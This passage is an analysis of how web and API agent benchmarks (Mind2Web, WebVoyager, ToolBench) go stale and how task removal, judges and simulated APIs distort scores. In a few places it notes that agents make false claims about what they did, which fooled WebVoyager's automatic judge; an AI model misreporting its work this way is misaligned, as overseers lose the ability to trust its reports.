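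The new set has 300 tasks on 136 websites:

| Origin | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Kept from Mind2Web | 167 |
| Rewritten from Mind2Web | 24 |
| Taken from Mind2Web-Live | 34 |
| Newly written, for websites with high traffic | 75 |

Roughly 344 of the 650 tasks passed the check for validity and a current trajectory. Xue and colleagues chose 167 of these to be as different from one another as possible, so the 167 are not all the tasks that still worked. When they rewrote tasks, they mostly made a requirement possible to meet or clarified the wording.

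The new set soon needed updates too. Its maintainers list every task they update on the dataset's page, *Online-Mind2Web* (2026). On 3 November 2025, seven months after the paper, they replaced 36 of the 300 tasks because these were no longer valid or involved a CAPTCHA. Three of the 36 had already needed an update in April. The maintainers changed ten more by 2 January 2026. They try to keep each replacement on the same website and at a similar length.

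### How fast the tasks go stale

The 47% loss covers more than a year. Mind2Web came out in June 2023 and the audit came out 22 months later, in April 2025. The workers must have made their recordings somewhat before Mind2Web's release. The 12.3% that Pan and colleagues found covers about a year, from June 2023 to June 2024, but counts only expired tasks.

To turn the 47% into a yearly rate, suppose that every task still in working order has the same chance of going stale each month. If r is the yearly loss, then

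(1 − r)^(22/12) = 0.53, so r = 1 − 0.53^(12/22) ≈ 29%.

With an interval of 20 or 24 months, the result would be 32% or 27%. The same calculation gives yearly rates for the other checks:

| Tasks checked | Period | What counts as a loss | Share lost | Implied yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 from Mind2Web, without dates | 12 months | Expired | 12.3% | 12% |
| 542 in Mind2Web-Live | 3 months | Expired | 1.3% | 5% |
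| 542 in Mind2Web-Live | 3 months | Expired, or recorded path changed | 3.3% | 13% |
| 650 from Mind2Web | 22 months | Invalid, or outdated trajectory | 47% | 29% |
| 300 in Online-Mind2Web | 7 months | Replaced as invalid or because of a CAPTCHA | 12% | 20% |

The rates differ partly because the definitions differ. The rates for Mind2Web-Live are also low because its tasks had no dates and people had just checked them on the current sites. Counting CAPTCHAs raises the rate for Online-Mind2Web, but the maintainers relied on feedback from users, who may have missed some broken tasks.

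The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Tasks with dates expire on a known day, and a redesign can break every task on a site at once. Mind2Web has about 17 tasks per site, so its losses probably come in clumps. The 29% is useful for comparing checks over different periods, but it is a poor forecast for any one website.

### Why Operator's 61% does not measure drift

Xue and colleagues tested six agents on the new benchmark, with people judging every run. Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time, had the highest success rate at 61.3%. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 reached 56.3%, and the other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. Some developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, so the new scores look like a sharp drop in performance.

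This comparison does not show that agents fail when websites change. WebVoyager also runs on live websites, and Operator had been out for only a few months, so the comparison is not between an old web and a new one. Xue and colleagues had also removed the tasks that site changes had made impossible, which, if anything, reduced the effect of drift on the results.

The tasks explain much of the gap. WebVoyager's tasks cover only 15 websites, and a language model generated many of them from modified Mind2Web examples. To test how hard they are, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searches Google, opens a result and looks for the answer on that page, without using the rest of the website. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, including about 3% of the hardest third. To prevent this shortcut in the main experiment, they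 started each agent on the task's website and told it not to use Google.

The judging also differed. The high WebVoyager scores were self-reported, according to a post by Xue, Qi and colleagues about the paper. At least one developer had relied on WebVoyager's automatic judge, which sometimes accepts an agent's false claims about what it did.

Operator's errors look more like carelessness than trouble with changed pages. In 57.7% of its failures, it applied the wrong filter or sorting, or none at all, and in another 19.6% it made navigation errors. Some of those sites may well have been redesigned since Operator was trained. To find out whether the redesigns contributed to the failures, researchers would have to give the same agent the same task on an old and a new version of the site.

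More recent results also show a gap between the two benchmarks. On 2 December 2026, the non-profit research institute Ai2 released a family of open web agents. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) describes them as working with the same pages and controls as people. The largest model scores 75.3% on Online-Mind2Web and 94.2% on WebVoyager, according to *MolmoWeb 2* (Le Fil IA, 2026). In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 65.8% on Online-Mind2Web. These are the latest published results, but the developer chose which models to compare, so a stronger agent may exist.

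The rise from 61.3% to 75.3% is not a clean measure of progress either, because people judged Operator, a language model (GPT-6 Luna) judged MolmoWeb 2, and the maintainers changed at least 46 tasks in between. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that runs the official leaderboard, ranks human-judged and automatically judged results separately. Scores can depend heavily on the judge, according to *Online-Mind2Web*, a tally of published results by the vendor Steel.dev. A Princeton University leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, still ranked SeeAct with GPT-5 first in October 2026, at 42.33%, but its maintainers had stopped adding new models.

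### Auditing an old task set

The audit outlined below separates the conditions that the 47% figure combines. It requires each task's wording, starting address, reference trajectory and any reference answer or automatic check. It also requires human checkers, because an agent's failure cannot show that a task is impossible.

If the set is too large to check in full, a random sample can be checked instead. With 100 tasks, a measured share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and with 650 tasks about four. The real margin is wider if many of the sampled tasks use the same website, so it helps to spread the sample over as many sites as possible.

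Testers should keep the conditions fixed and record them, including the date, the country, the browser and whether they were logged in. Location can greatly affect the results. Pan and colleagues ran the same GPT-3.5 agent from three countries, and it completed 21.2% of the tasks from Singapore, 16.5% from the United States and 8.65% from the United Kingdom. An auditor in London who tests American shopping tasks could mistake a regional version of a site for a redesign.

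Then take each task through these checks:

1. **Read the wording before opening the site.** If a date has passed, the wording is stale, but this says nothing about the website. Move the date forward by a sensible amount, mark the task as reworded and continue. If two readers disagree about what the task asks for, set it aside as ambiguous, since they would also disagree about whether someone had completed it.

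2. **Open the starting address.** If the company has closed the site and no successor offers the same service, the task is unsolvable. A CAPTCHA, a login wall or a regional block supports only the verdict "blocked". Try again on another day and from the country where the workers made the recording. If a person gets through and the agent doesn't, record the task as possible for people but blocked for agents.

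3. **Replay the reference trajectory.** If it reaches the right result, the trajectory is current. If it stops, note the step and what has changed there. The verdict so far is only that the trajectory is outdated, once a second attempt has ruled out a brief fault. A replay can also run to the end and click the wrong things, so compare the final page, the filters or the contents of the basket with what the task asks for.

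4. **Ask a person to do the task without the recording.** Do this even when the replay failed at the first step. If the person succeeds, the task is solvable, and the new recording can replace the old one. If the person fails, ask someone else. Call the task unsolvable only if both fail and can point to a reason, such as a missing feature or a discontinued product. Without a reason, the honest verdict is "undetermined".

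5. **Compare the person's result with the reference answer and the automatic checks.** If the controls are the same but the answer is different, the cause is content drift, and the task needs a new answer. If an automatic check rejects a run that was clearly correct, the check is out of date.

6. **Run the agent on the tasks that a person could do.** Use the same location and, if possible, the same day, and repeat each run several times. If the agent fails where the person succeeded, and nothing blocked it, the failure is the agent's. If the agent succeeds and the old scoring rejects the run, the error is in the scoring.

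The results should include a separate count for each verdict. A task can have more than one verdict, such as an outdated trajectory and an outdated answer, so the counts may add up to more than the number of tasks.

Suppose the replay of the Dota 2 task stops because it cannot find the button that adds all the add-ons to the basket. The trajectory is outdated, but a person finds the button in a new place and completes the task, so it is still solvable. If the automatic check rejects the person's click because the element's path has changed, the check needs repair too. If Steam had removed the button, the person might still be able to complete the task by adding each item separately. The task would be unsolvable as written only if Steam no longer sold any add-ons for the game.

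## Keeping scores comparable when live tasks expire

After an audit identifies stale tasks, a benchmark's maintainers have to decide what to do with them, and each option changes what a score means. On WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks, developers have mostly made these decisions separately, so their scores are percentages of different task sets.

### Leaving, deleting, rewording or replacing a stale task

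If the maintainers leave every stale task in place, the old scores need no correction, but the highest possible score falls. With 60 unsolvable tasks among 643, a perfect agent scores 90.7%. An agent tested this year then looks worse than an equally good one tested two years ago.

Deleting the unsolvable tasks brings the maximum back to 100%, but it also raises new scores relative to old ones. Anyone can correct for this by dropping the same tasks from the old results and recalculating, but only if developers published a result for every task and not just an overall percentage.

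Rewording a task is the usual remedy when its dates have passed, and it keeps the number of tasks the same. But it can change the task's difficulty. Many calendars show one month at a time, so booking a hotel eight months ahead takes more clicks than booking one three weeks ahead.

Replacing expired tasks makes old scores the hardest to compare, because earlier agents never attempted the new tasks. Online-Mind2Web replaced 36 of its 300 tasks, which left earlier results comparable on at most the other 264. Xue and colleagues promised replacements of similar difficulty, which they measure by the number of steps a person needs. Tasks with up to five steps are easy, those with six to ten are medium, and longer ones are hard. Matching step counts keeps the mix of short and long tasks stable, but a five-step task with an awkward calendar may still be harder than a five-step search.

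### One agent, three scores

Suppose an invented agent solves 450 WebVoyager tasks. Its score depends on how many tasks its developer counts:

| Tasks counted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 643, the full set | 450 / 643 | 70.0% |
| 588, after removing 55 | 450 / 588 | 76.5% |
| 536, after removing 107 | 450 / 536 | 84.0% |

The agent gains 14 points without solving another task. All three set sizes come from real evaluations. The calculation assumes that the agent solved none of the 107 removed tasks. If it had solved 17 of them, its score on the smallest set would be 433 / 536, or 80.8%.

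All three scores are valid in themselves. If all 107 removed tasks are impossible, 84.0% is the best measure of the agent's ability. But a developer who removes tasks because no agent has solved them also removes tasks that are possible but hard.

Suppose only 48 of the 107 tasks are impossible and the other 59 are hard. The fair score is 450 / 595, or 75.6%. A better agent that solves the same 450 tasks plus 30 of the hard ones should score 80.7%. On the set of 536, both agents score 84.0% because the tasks on which they differ have been removed. The bias is worse if developers look only at their own agent's failures, since each developer then removes the tasks that are hardest for their own agent.

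### How developers changed WebVoyager

In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people check each of the 643 tasks and compared how developers had run them. Most of the researchers work at Emergence AI, which has its own web agent and so competes with some of the companies they criticise.

One of those companies is Browser Use, which makes an open-source agent of the same name. In *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, Zunic reports a success rate of 89.1% after removing 55 tasks and adding a year to dates that had passed. (Zunic says 586 tasks remained, although 643 minus 55 is 588.) Akkil and colleagues object that many of the 55 were merely difficult.

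They also object to the scoring. A language model judged each run as a success, a failure or unknown, and people reviewed only the failures and unknowns. Their review can correct a run wrongly marked as a failure, but not one wrongly marked as a success.

Skyvern, another agent developer, removed only eight tasks. One of them asked when Apple's Vision Pro headset would be released, which had already happened. Skyvern also updated the dates and answers of many booking tasks, and scored 85.85%. Akkil and colleagues found that some of its other edits had made tasks easier. For example, a task that asked for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe, which often meant going through several pages of results, now accepts 4.5 stars. Zunic mentions missing chocolate chip cookie recipes as an example of an impossible task, so the two companies may have handled the same problem differently.

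Both companies published lists of their changes, so outsiders can argue about the details. OpenAI removed an unknown number of tasks before reporting 87% for Operator, and Google DeepMind did the same for its agent, Project Mariner.

Where the number of tasks is known, the reported score can be converted to the full set by counting every removed task as a failure:

| Agent | Tasks counted | Reported score | Removed tasks counted as failures |
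|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 588 | 89.1% | 81.5% |
| Kura | 602 | 87.0% | 81.5% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.85% | 84.8% |
| Convergence | 640 | 82% | 81.6% |
| Operator | Unknown | 87% | Unknown |

Browser Use leads Skyvern by three points in the reported scores but trails it by three in the converted ones, so the choice of tasks is enough to reverse their order. This doesn't make Skyvern the better agent, because it had easier versions of some tasks and a different judge. Steel.dev, a vendor, ranks such scores in a single list on its *WebVoyager* leaderboard, where Kura and Operator tie for eighth place, but it warns readers that the results are unusually sensitive to task drift, removed tasks and the choice of evaluator.

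### The Emergence protocol

Akkil and colleagues propose a shared set of 535 tasks, 35 for each of 14 websites and 45 for search engines, with fixed rules for running them. Every task names its website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. In the original set, the agent started on the intended site but could switch to a search engine if it got stuck.

More than 75 of the original tasks contained fixed dates. One team had moved them forward eight months, while many others did not explain how they had handled them. In the new set, a script calculates the dates on the day of the test, so a task about a hotel in Bali always asks for a stay from 20 to 24 days ahead. A search for locksmiths who are "open now" became a search for locksmiths open at 10 a.m., which no longer depends on when the test takes place.

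About 15% of the original tasks hardly needed a web agent. For instance, a model could probably give the men's 100-metre world record from memory. Akkil and colleagues replaced these tasks with harder ones, such as finding a forecast in an old Adobe earnings release.

The protocol also covers obstacles unrelated to the agent's ability. Testers should use an internet address in the United States. A person may step in only to clear a CAPTCHA on a website the task needs, and testers may repeat a run only after an outside problem such as an outage. Bugs in the agent count as failures. The developers of two earlier agents counted CAPTCHAs as failures, and most others did not say how they handled them. Letting a person clear CAPTCHAs overstates what the agent could do unattended, as does leaving out blocked sites.

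People judge each run against written criteria for that task, and they agreed with one another 95.9% of the time. Under these rules, Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, including every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com. Its runs took between 29 seconds and 23 minutes.

Akkil and colleagues contrast the 68.6% with OpenAI's 87%, but the tasks, rules and judging all differ, so the new figure does not correct the old one. The loss of the easy tasks probably explains little of the gap. Even if Operator had solved all of them, removing 15% of the set would lower 87% only to about 85%. If it had then failed all the harder tasks, about 10% of the new set, it would still have scored about 76%. The remaining difference could come from the stricter rules, human judging, changed websites or OpenAI's unknown selection of tasks.

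They suggest that when a task becomes impossible, the maintainers should formally remove it and update the success rates of all earlier agents. This is the best way to handle deletions if the results for each task are available. It can't make Emergence WebVoyager scores comparable with the older ones, because many of the benchmark's tasks are new.

### Removing tasks by rule

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) shows how to shrink a task set without choosing tasks by their results. To test a small web agent on live websites, the researchers fixed the task lists once for all versions of the agent. They could remove a task because of its website or the task's wording, but not because of whether any version had solved it.

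They reduced WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536 in three steps:

- They removed 48 tasks that the developers of two other agents, Fara-7B and MolmoWeb, had treated as impossible.
- They removed 43 tasks on the Cambridge Dictionary site, which blocked their browser. In two full test runs, 93% of the attempts there ended with the agent reporting a bot check, compared with at most 2.4% on any other site.
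- They removed 16 tasks whose wording was outdated. They found these by comparing their text with a newer version of the task file.

They also moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years.

No list of impossible tasks existed for Online-Mind2Web, so Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed only websites that blocked agents. They removed a site if at least half of the attempts on it ended with the agent reporting a block. This excluded nine sites with 20 tasks in total, leaving 280 of the 300 tasks.

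One version of their agent ran on both the full and the reduced sets:

| Benchmark | Full set | Reduced set |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 60.3% of 643 | 69.2% of 536 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 25.7% of 300 | 26.1% of 280 |

Pham-Dinh and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their results with scores on the full sets. The nine-point rise on WebVoyager comes entirely from the choice of tasks. The judge had accepted the agent's work on 17 of the 107 removed tasks, so either some of them were still possible or the judge was wrong.

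Their rules are clearly better than removing whatever an agent fails, but they don't guarantee that a removed task was impossible. The list of 48 came from other developers, whose reasons may have been weaker. The rule for blocked sites also removes tasks that sometimes worked. On drugs.com, 9 of 16 attempts were blocked, and all eight of the site's tasks were removed. A team on another network might have been able to keep them. The pace of testing also matters. Pham-Dinh and colleagues waited two minutes between attempts on the same Online-Mind2Web site because bot checks had become more frequent as they sent more requests.

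### Scoring when pages and answers change

A task can remain possible after its scoring goes out of date. One common scoring method, used in Mind2Web-Live, checks web addresses and page elements. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes maintaining such checks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a whole computer, including a browser. About ten people spent roughly two months on about 300 reported problems, only some of which came from changed websites.

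When changes to a page's code had broken a check, XLANG Lab often switched to checking the page's address. But addresses also change, and after Apple altered the parameters in the address of its product comparison page, the lab added a function that accepts approximate matches. Other tasks needed more than a new check. Speedtest.net had dropped the option to export results as a file, and the ticket seller SeatGeek blocked agents so aggressively that the team moved a task to a similar site.

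Stored answers avoid the dependence on addresses and page elements, but they are vulnerable to content drift. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, describes an agent that came second in a contest based on WebRetriever, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, each with one exact answer. Han sorted 100 public tasks by the best outcome in any run. The counts are approximate and overlap slightly:

| Best outcome | Tasks |
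|---|---|
| Correct answer | About 55 |
| Reference answer outdated or defined differently | 13 |
| Website unreachable from Han's network | 16 |
| Image CAPTCHA, controls drawn as a picture, or an answer that needs a typed address or several pages | 6 |
| Agent unable to operate a frame, chart or control | About 4 |
| Path not found, or wrong decision | 3 |

A simple count would give the agent about 45 failures, but roughly 29 of them come from unreachable sites or doubtful reference answers. Only some of the 13 doubtful answers reflect drift, having gone out of date when a site updated its data. Others used a different definition from the start, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. Han suggests storing each reference answer with a dated screenshot of the evidence, so that a maintainer could see whether the number on the page has changed or the annotator read a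 different number.

A third method uses a language model to judge the agent's screenshots, so it needs no fixed path or stored answer. Xue and colleagues built WebJudge, a judge of this kind, for Online-Mind2Web. It first lists the task's requirements, such as a location and a minimum rating. It then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the highest-rated ones. Finally, it decides whether these screenshots and the list of actions show that the agent met every requirement. WebJudge ignores the agent's final message, which had often misled WebVoyager's judge.

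With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of the runs, and WebVoyager's judge agreed on 78.7%. Agreement of about 85% is enough to tell a weak agent from a strong one, but not to rank two that are a few points apart. The errors also don't cancel out. For the same Operator runs, WebJudge gave a success rate of 58.3% with o4-mini and 71.8% with GPT-4o, while people gave 61.3%.

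Fixed rules are not necessarily more accurate, even when the websites stay the same. Xue and colleagues also compared several judges on recorded runs from three older benchmarks with controlled sites. The official rules gave lower success rates than people did in every case, by 9.8 points on average. WebJudge's average gap from people's rates was smaller with GPT-4o, at 5.9 points, but slightly larger with o4-mini, at 10.5.

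A model judge can also become unavailable. Pham-Dinh and colleagues had to use GPT-4o to score WebVoyager runs because OpenAI had retired the model in the official scoring script. If developers keep the screenshots from old runs, they can at least score the old and new agents with the same new judge. Akkil and colleagues recommend human judging until someone has validated an automatic judge more thoroughly.

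### Maintenance policies

The benchmark *Mind2Web 2* (2025) reduces the need for repairs through its choice of tasks. Its 130 tasks ask for information that an agent can usually gather from any suitable website. A program written for each task checks whether the answer meets the requirements and whether the cited pages support it, so a furniture shop can change its catalogue without making a stored answer obsolete. The maintainers excluded questions whose answers change constantly, such as exchange rates. They promise to review the tasks periodically and invite reports from users. If website changes greatly alter a task's difficulty, they promise to update it or replace it with one of similar complexity and scope.

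In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) adopt a similar policy for KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which agents research a topic online and produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation. They list the 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose reference data came from websites, and promise to check these by hand regularly. Automatic checks will run alongside the manual ones and replace them only if they prove consistently accurate.

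Each change to a task or its scoring creates a new version of KNOWS, and the old versions stay available. Gill and colleagues say this keeps earlier results interpretable and reproducible. The results do stay interpretable, because anyone can look up what an agent had to do, but they may not be reproducible, because the archived tasks don't include the websites as they were. Gill and colleagues decided against using saved pages because these would limit where an agent could search.

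XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld in place. To keep scores continuous, it changed a task's wording only when it couldn't fix the problem by changing the scoring. It also logged the fixes and marked tasks likely to break again. Even so, it tells users to compare new results only with other new results. The lab also found that people were running their own versions of the benchmark, some with tasks altered to get higher scores, so it now offers to run agents itself for a verified leaderboard.

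Despite such efforts, the research group Epoch AI notes that changes to OSWorld's data may explain some of the differences between scores on the benchmark. XLANG Lab avoided some of this confusion by releasing its later, harder set of 108 tasks as a separate benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, which Epoch AI also lists separately.

### What a published score should state

A reader needs enough information to tell whether two scores measure the same thing. For a test on the live web, that means:

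- **The tasks:** the version of the set, the number of tasks attempted and solved, and a list of every removed or reworded task with the reason.
- **The result for each task:** without it, nobody can recalculate the score after a later deletion.
- **The conditions:** the dates of the test, the country, the limit on steps or time, whether the agent could use a search engine, and the rules for CAPTCHAs and repeated runs.
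- **The judge:** a person or a model, the exact model version and its measured agreement with people. Videos or screenshots allow others to check the verdicts.
- **The number of runs and the spread between them:** websites and agents both vary from one run to the next.

The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard comes close to providing some of these items. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on 1 August 2026 with a limit of 100 steps, no accessibility tree and a single run. The table also gives a standard deviation of 0.0, but a single run can't show how consistent the model is.

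The invented agent's developer could report its score like this: "The agent solved 450 of 536 WebVoyager tasks (84.0%) in one run from the United States on 1–3 December 2026. Two people judged the results. We removed 48 tasks as impossible, 43 because a site blocked us and 16 because their wording was outdated. If these 107 tasks are counted as failures, the score is 70.0%. The result and screenshots for every task are public."

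## Re-running archived API tasks and replacing dead services

ToolBench is the best-documented case of an API benchmark going out of date. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *ToolLLM* and built it from services on RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish APIs. They collected 53,190 APIs and discarded those that failed a test call, responded slowly or returned error messages, which left 16,464. ChatGPT then wrote tasks for these APIs. The test set has 1,100 tasks, some of which need one tool (a group of related APIs from one provider) and others several.

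### Calling 16,464 APIs again

In early 2024, about half a year after ToolBench came out, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new calls for the APIs and sorted the responses by keyword:

| Result | APIs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| Could not connect | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |
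| Parameter error | 591 | 3.6% |
| Not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other error | 248 | 1.5% |

The 55.6% of ToolBench's APIs that failed include many with parsing errors, the largest group of failures. These errors came from mistakes in processing ToolBench's local copy of the documentation, so they are not evidence that the services had died, and Guo and colleagues later fixed them. Of the 12,217 APIs without parsing errors, 59.8% worked. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes the full 55.6% as "no longer available".

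The remaining categories are rough. "Could not connect" includes timeouts and rate limits, which may be temporary. "Not authorised" includes services that ToolBench's shared key was no longer subscribed to, so other customers might still have been able to use them. The parameter errors are the closest to a renamed field like Stripe's `delay_days`, but a badly written call from GPT-4 Turbo would have produced the same message.

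### Pass rates that could not be reproduced

Guo and colleagues also re-ran four agents on 200 single-tool tasks. Two used GPT-3.5 and two used ToolLLaMA, a model that Qin and colleagues had trained on ToolBench. For each model, one agent worked straight through a task, while the other used a search method that let it abandon a dead end and try another branch.

| Agent | Published pass rate | Re-run |
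|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with search | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| ToolLLaMA | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ToolLLaMA with search | 57.0% | 34.0% |

(The paper gives the first fall as 32.5%, which would fit a re-run score of 28.0% and not 35.2%.)

ToolLLaMA's large losses may not all be due to the APIs. In September 2024 the research group reported problems in the code it had used to run ToolLLaMA (THUNLP-MT's code repository *StableToolBench*, 2024). Correcting the code raised the model's average score on the group's new benchmark from 33.9% to 48.2% without search, and from 46.6% to 54.6% with it. If the re-run used the faulty code, that code caused part of the apparent decay.

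### How a dead service could count as a pass

ToolBench's scoring made the effect of dead services hard to see. GPT-3.5 judged both whether a task was solvable and whether the agent had solved it. According to Guo and colleagues, an unsolvable task counted as a pass whatever the agent answered. Qin and colleagues' written rules are a little stricter. Under them, an agent fails if it invents an answer to an unsolvable task, but it passes if it gives up on a solvable task after trying all the APIs and getting nothing useful.

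These rules are fair to the agent, which can't be blamed for a service that has shut down. The trouble is what they do to the score. *EcoAct* (2024) gives the formula, leaving aside the unsure cases:

pass rate = (unsolvable + solved) / (unsolvable + solved + unsolved)

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and then the services behind 40 tasks close, including 20 that the agent had solved. If the judge labels all 40 unsolvable and counts them as passes, the pass rate rises to (40 + 30) / 100, or 70%, even though the agent solves 20 fewer tasks. If the judge doesn't detect the closures, the pass rate falls to 30%.

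GPT-3.5 was an inconsistent judge. Guo and colleagues ran the GPT-3.5 agent six times on the same 200 tasks, and the judge called between 116 and 168 of them solvable. In one run with search, the agent solved only 17 tasks but was credited with 101 passes, a pass rate of 50.5%. The judge had called 68 tasks unsolvable, and these counted as passes. Together with the 17 solved tasks, they account for at most 85 passes, so at least 16 must have come from the random verdicts that ToolBench assigned when the judge was unsure.

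Search raised the average pass rate from 34% to about 51% in these runs, but the average number of solved tasks rose only from about 18 to 20. Most of the gain came from the judge labeling more tasks unsolvable after a run with search.

When people checked the judge models' decisions, GPT-3.5 was right about solvability in 65% of cases and about answers in 68%. GPT-4 Turbo was right in 80% and 74%, so Guo and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with it.

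### Switching off working tools

Guo and colleagues tested how dead services affect an agent's score by disabling a random 0%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tools that still worked. An agent that called a disabled tool received a message that the API had returned no useful information. The researchers kept only the solvable tasks from the same group of 200 as before and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers, so an agent no longer got a pass because a service was dead.

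Scores dropped considerably as more tools went down. Because nothing else changed, this is better evidence than the failed attempt to reproduce the published scores, where the APIs, the judge and possibly the code all contributed to the gap. But it covers only services that fail openly, and a tool that returned a wrong but plausible value might have had a different effect.

### Stored, real and imitated responses

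Guo and colleagues' remedy was a virtual server that stands between the agent and the APIs. Suppose an agent asks a weather API for tomorrow's forecast in Leeds. The server handles the call in this order:

1. It looks for a stored response to the same call. The category, tool, API name and arguments all have to match, so a response stored for "Leeds, UK" may not help an agent that asks for "Leeds".
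2. If it finds none, it calls the real API and returns the response if the call succeeds.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo imitates it. The model receives the API's documentation and up to five stored calls as examples, and writes a forecast in the same format.

The server then saves the new response, so that the next agent to make the same call gets the same forecast.

With this server in place, the researchers switched off tools again, this time on all six groups of tasks. No agent's average moved by more than 3.7 points between any two settings, even with half the tools disabled. The design makes this likely, because the server answers every call to a disabled tool with an imitated response. The result shows that agents score about as well with imitated responses as with real ones, but it doesn't show that the imitated responses are correct.

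The repeatability of the scores depends on how many of the agents' calls the store covers. The store began with calls from ToolBench's own data, which covered about 12% of the agents' calls. After Guo and colleagues added the calls from their experiments, it covered about 97% for the four agents whose earlier runs had helped fill it, but only 76% to 91% for agents based on newer models. An agent that works differently from earlier ones makes calls that aren't in the store, so its run may mix stored responses from 2023 with live and invented ones.

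A year later, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *CodeTool* that some calls failed because the store had no response for them, even with the same API and parameters as in the original experiments. They removed the tasks they could not reproduce, which cut the set from 765 to 580. The group that combines tools from a themed collection shrank from 61 tasks to 17. Calls with no stored response should have gone to the real API and then to the imitation, so those steps presumably didn't work in their set-up.

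### The vote on 1,100 tasks

Guo and colleagues cut the 1,100 tasks to 765 by having GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 judge once, in advance, whether each task was solvable, so that solvability no longer changed from run to run. According to the paper, a task stayed if "more than two models" called it solvable, which would mean all three, but THUNLP-MT describes a majority vote, for which two are enough.

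The vote removed 335 tasks, and tasks with several tools suffered most. Of the single-tool tasks, 79% survived, compared with 58% of the others.

The models read the task and the list of tools, and were told to reject tasks with invalid details, such as a fake email address, or missing ones, such as the name of the restaurant to navigate to. Such faults date from 2023, when ChatGPT wrote the tasks and was told to make up details like addresses and company names. Unlike the website audit, the vote did not look for stale tasks. A task whose only service had shut down could pass because its wording and documentation still looked fine.

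*Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) still reports scores on the same 765 tasks.

### A probable slip in the scoring weights

The new score, the solvable pass rate, gives partial credit. Guo and colleagues write that an answer labelled "Solved" earns 1 point, "Unsolved" 0.5 and "Unsure" 0, which would reward a clear failure more than a doubtful success. Lu and colleagues repeat this order.

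The published scores also suggest that the last two weights are the wrong way round. On one group of tasks, ToolLLaMA scored 25.2%. Let s, u and n be the shares of solved, unsolved and unsure answers. With the printed weights,

s + 0.5u = 0.252 and s + u + n = 1, so n = 0.496 + s.

The judge would have been unsure about at least half of the answers. In the six earlier runs, GPT-3.5 was unsure about 5% to 11% of them. The change of judge to GPT-4 Turbo is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The intended weights are almost certainly 0.5 for "Unsure" and 0 for "Unsolved".

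An agent with 50 solved, 40 unsolved and 10 unsure answers gets 55% with the sensible weights and 70% with the printed ones, so it is worth checking the weights in the evaluation script before recalculating a score.

Changing the judge can also change scores, so stable API responses alone don't make them comparable. In June 2024, THUNLP-MT replaced the version of GPT-4 Turbo it used as a judge with another version because the first gave unstable verdicts. The agents' runs from February stayed the same, but the score of the GPT-4 Turbo agent with search fell from 73.2% to 60.6%, and it lost first place to GPT-3.5 with search, which scored 63.0%.

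### What an imitated service can show

A simulation suits the narrow purpose of comparing agents on the same tasks under the same conditions. In *SEAL*, Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2024) went further than the virtual server and replaced every API with stored GPT-4 imitations. They acknowledge that the responses may be fabricated, but consider reliable and repeatable APIs essential for a benchmark.

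That is a reasonable trade for testing whether an agent can choose a tool, fill in its parameters and combine the results. An invented temperature for Leeds does no harm in such a test. Guo and colleagues likewise require only that a response be plausible. People shown pairs of real and imitated responses from 70 APIs could not reliably tell which was which. In a separate check of 50 imitated responses, a human reviewer found that 90% reasonably followed the documentation.

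But the documentation describes the API as it was when ToolBench copied it. If the weather service has since renamed its `city` parameter to `location`, an agent that sends `city` succeeds in the simulation but fails in real use. A high score therefore shows that the agent can use the old interface, which may no longer exist.

The imitation may also be too forgiving. Guo and colleagues instruct GPT-4 Turbo to leave the error field empty and always return practical content. A real weather service would reject a call without a required parameter, while the imitation is likely to return a forecast anyway. Kim and colleagues' results on ToolBench tasks would fit this. With a pool of 100 APIs, only 39% of their agent's parameters matched the reference, but it passed 82% of the tasks. Other explanations are possible, since many tasks have more than one valid call and the researchers describe ToolBench's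 reference answers as somewhat outdated.

For these reasons, a benchmark with a virtual server should record whether each response was stored, live or imitated. Readers could then check whether an agent's lead depends on the imitated responses.

### MirrorAPI, a trained simulator

A simulator based on a commercial model can change or disappear with the model. In 2025 the same group released a replacement, MirrorAPI, that anyone can download and keep (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*). To train it, they called working APIs on RapidAPI up to 200 times each and recorded the responses. After filtering these and adding examples written by GPT-4o, they had 95,272 pairs of requests and responses from 7,437 APIs, which they used to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They kept around 10,000 failed calls with missing or wrong parameters so that the simulator would learn to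 reject bad requests.

The training worked best where the researchers had recorded an API's behaviour. They measured similarity to the real response with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100:

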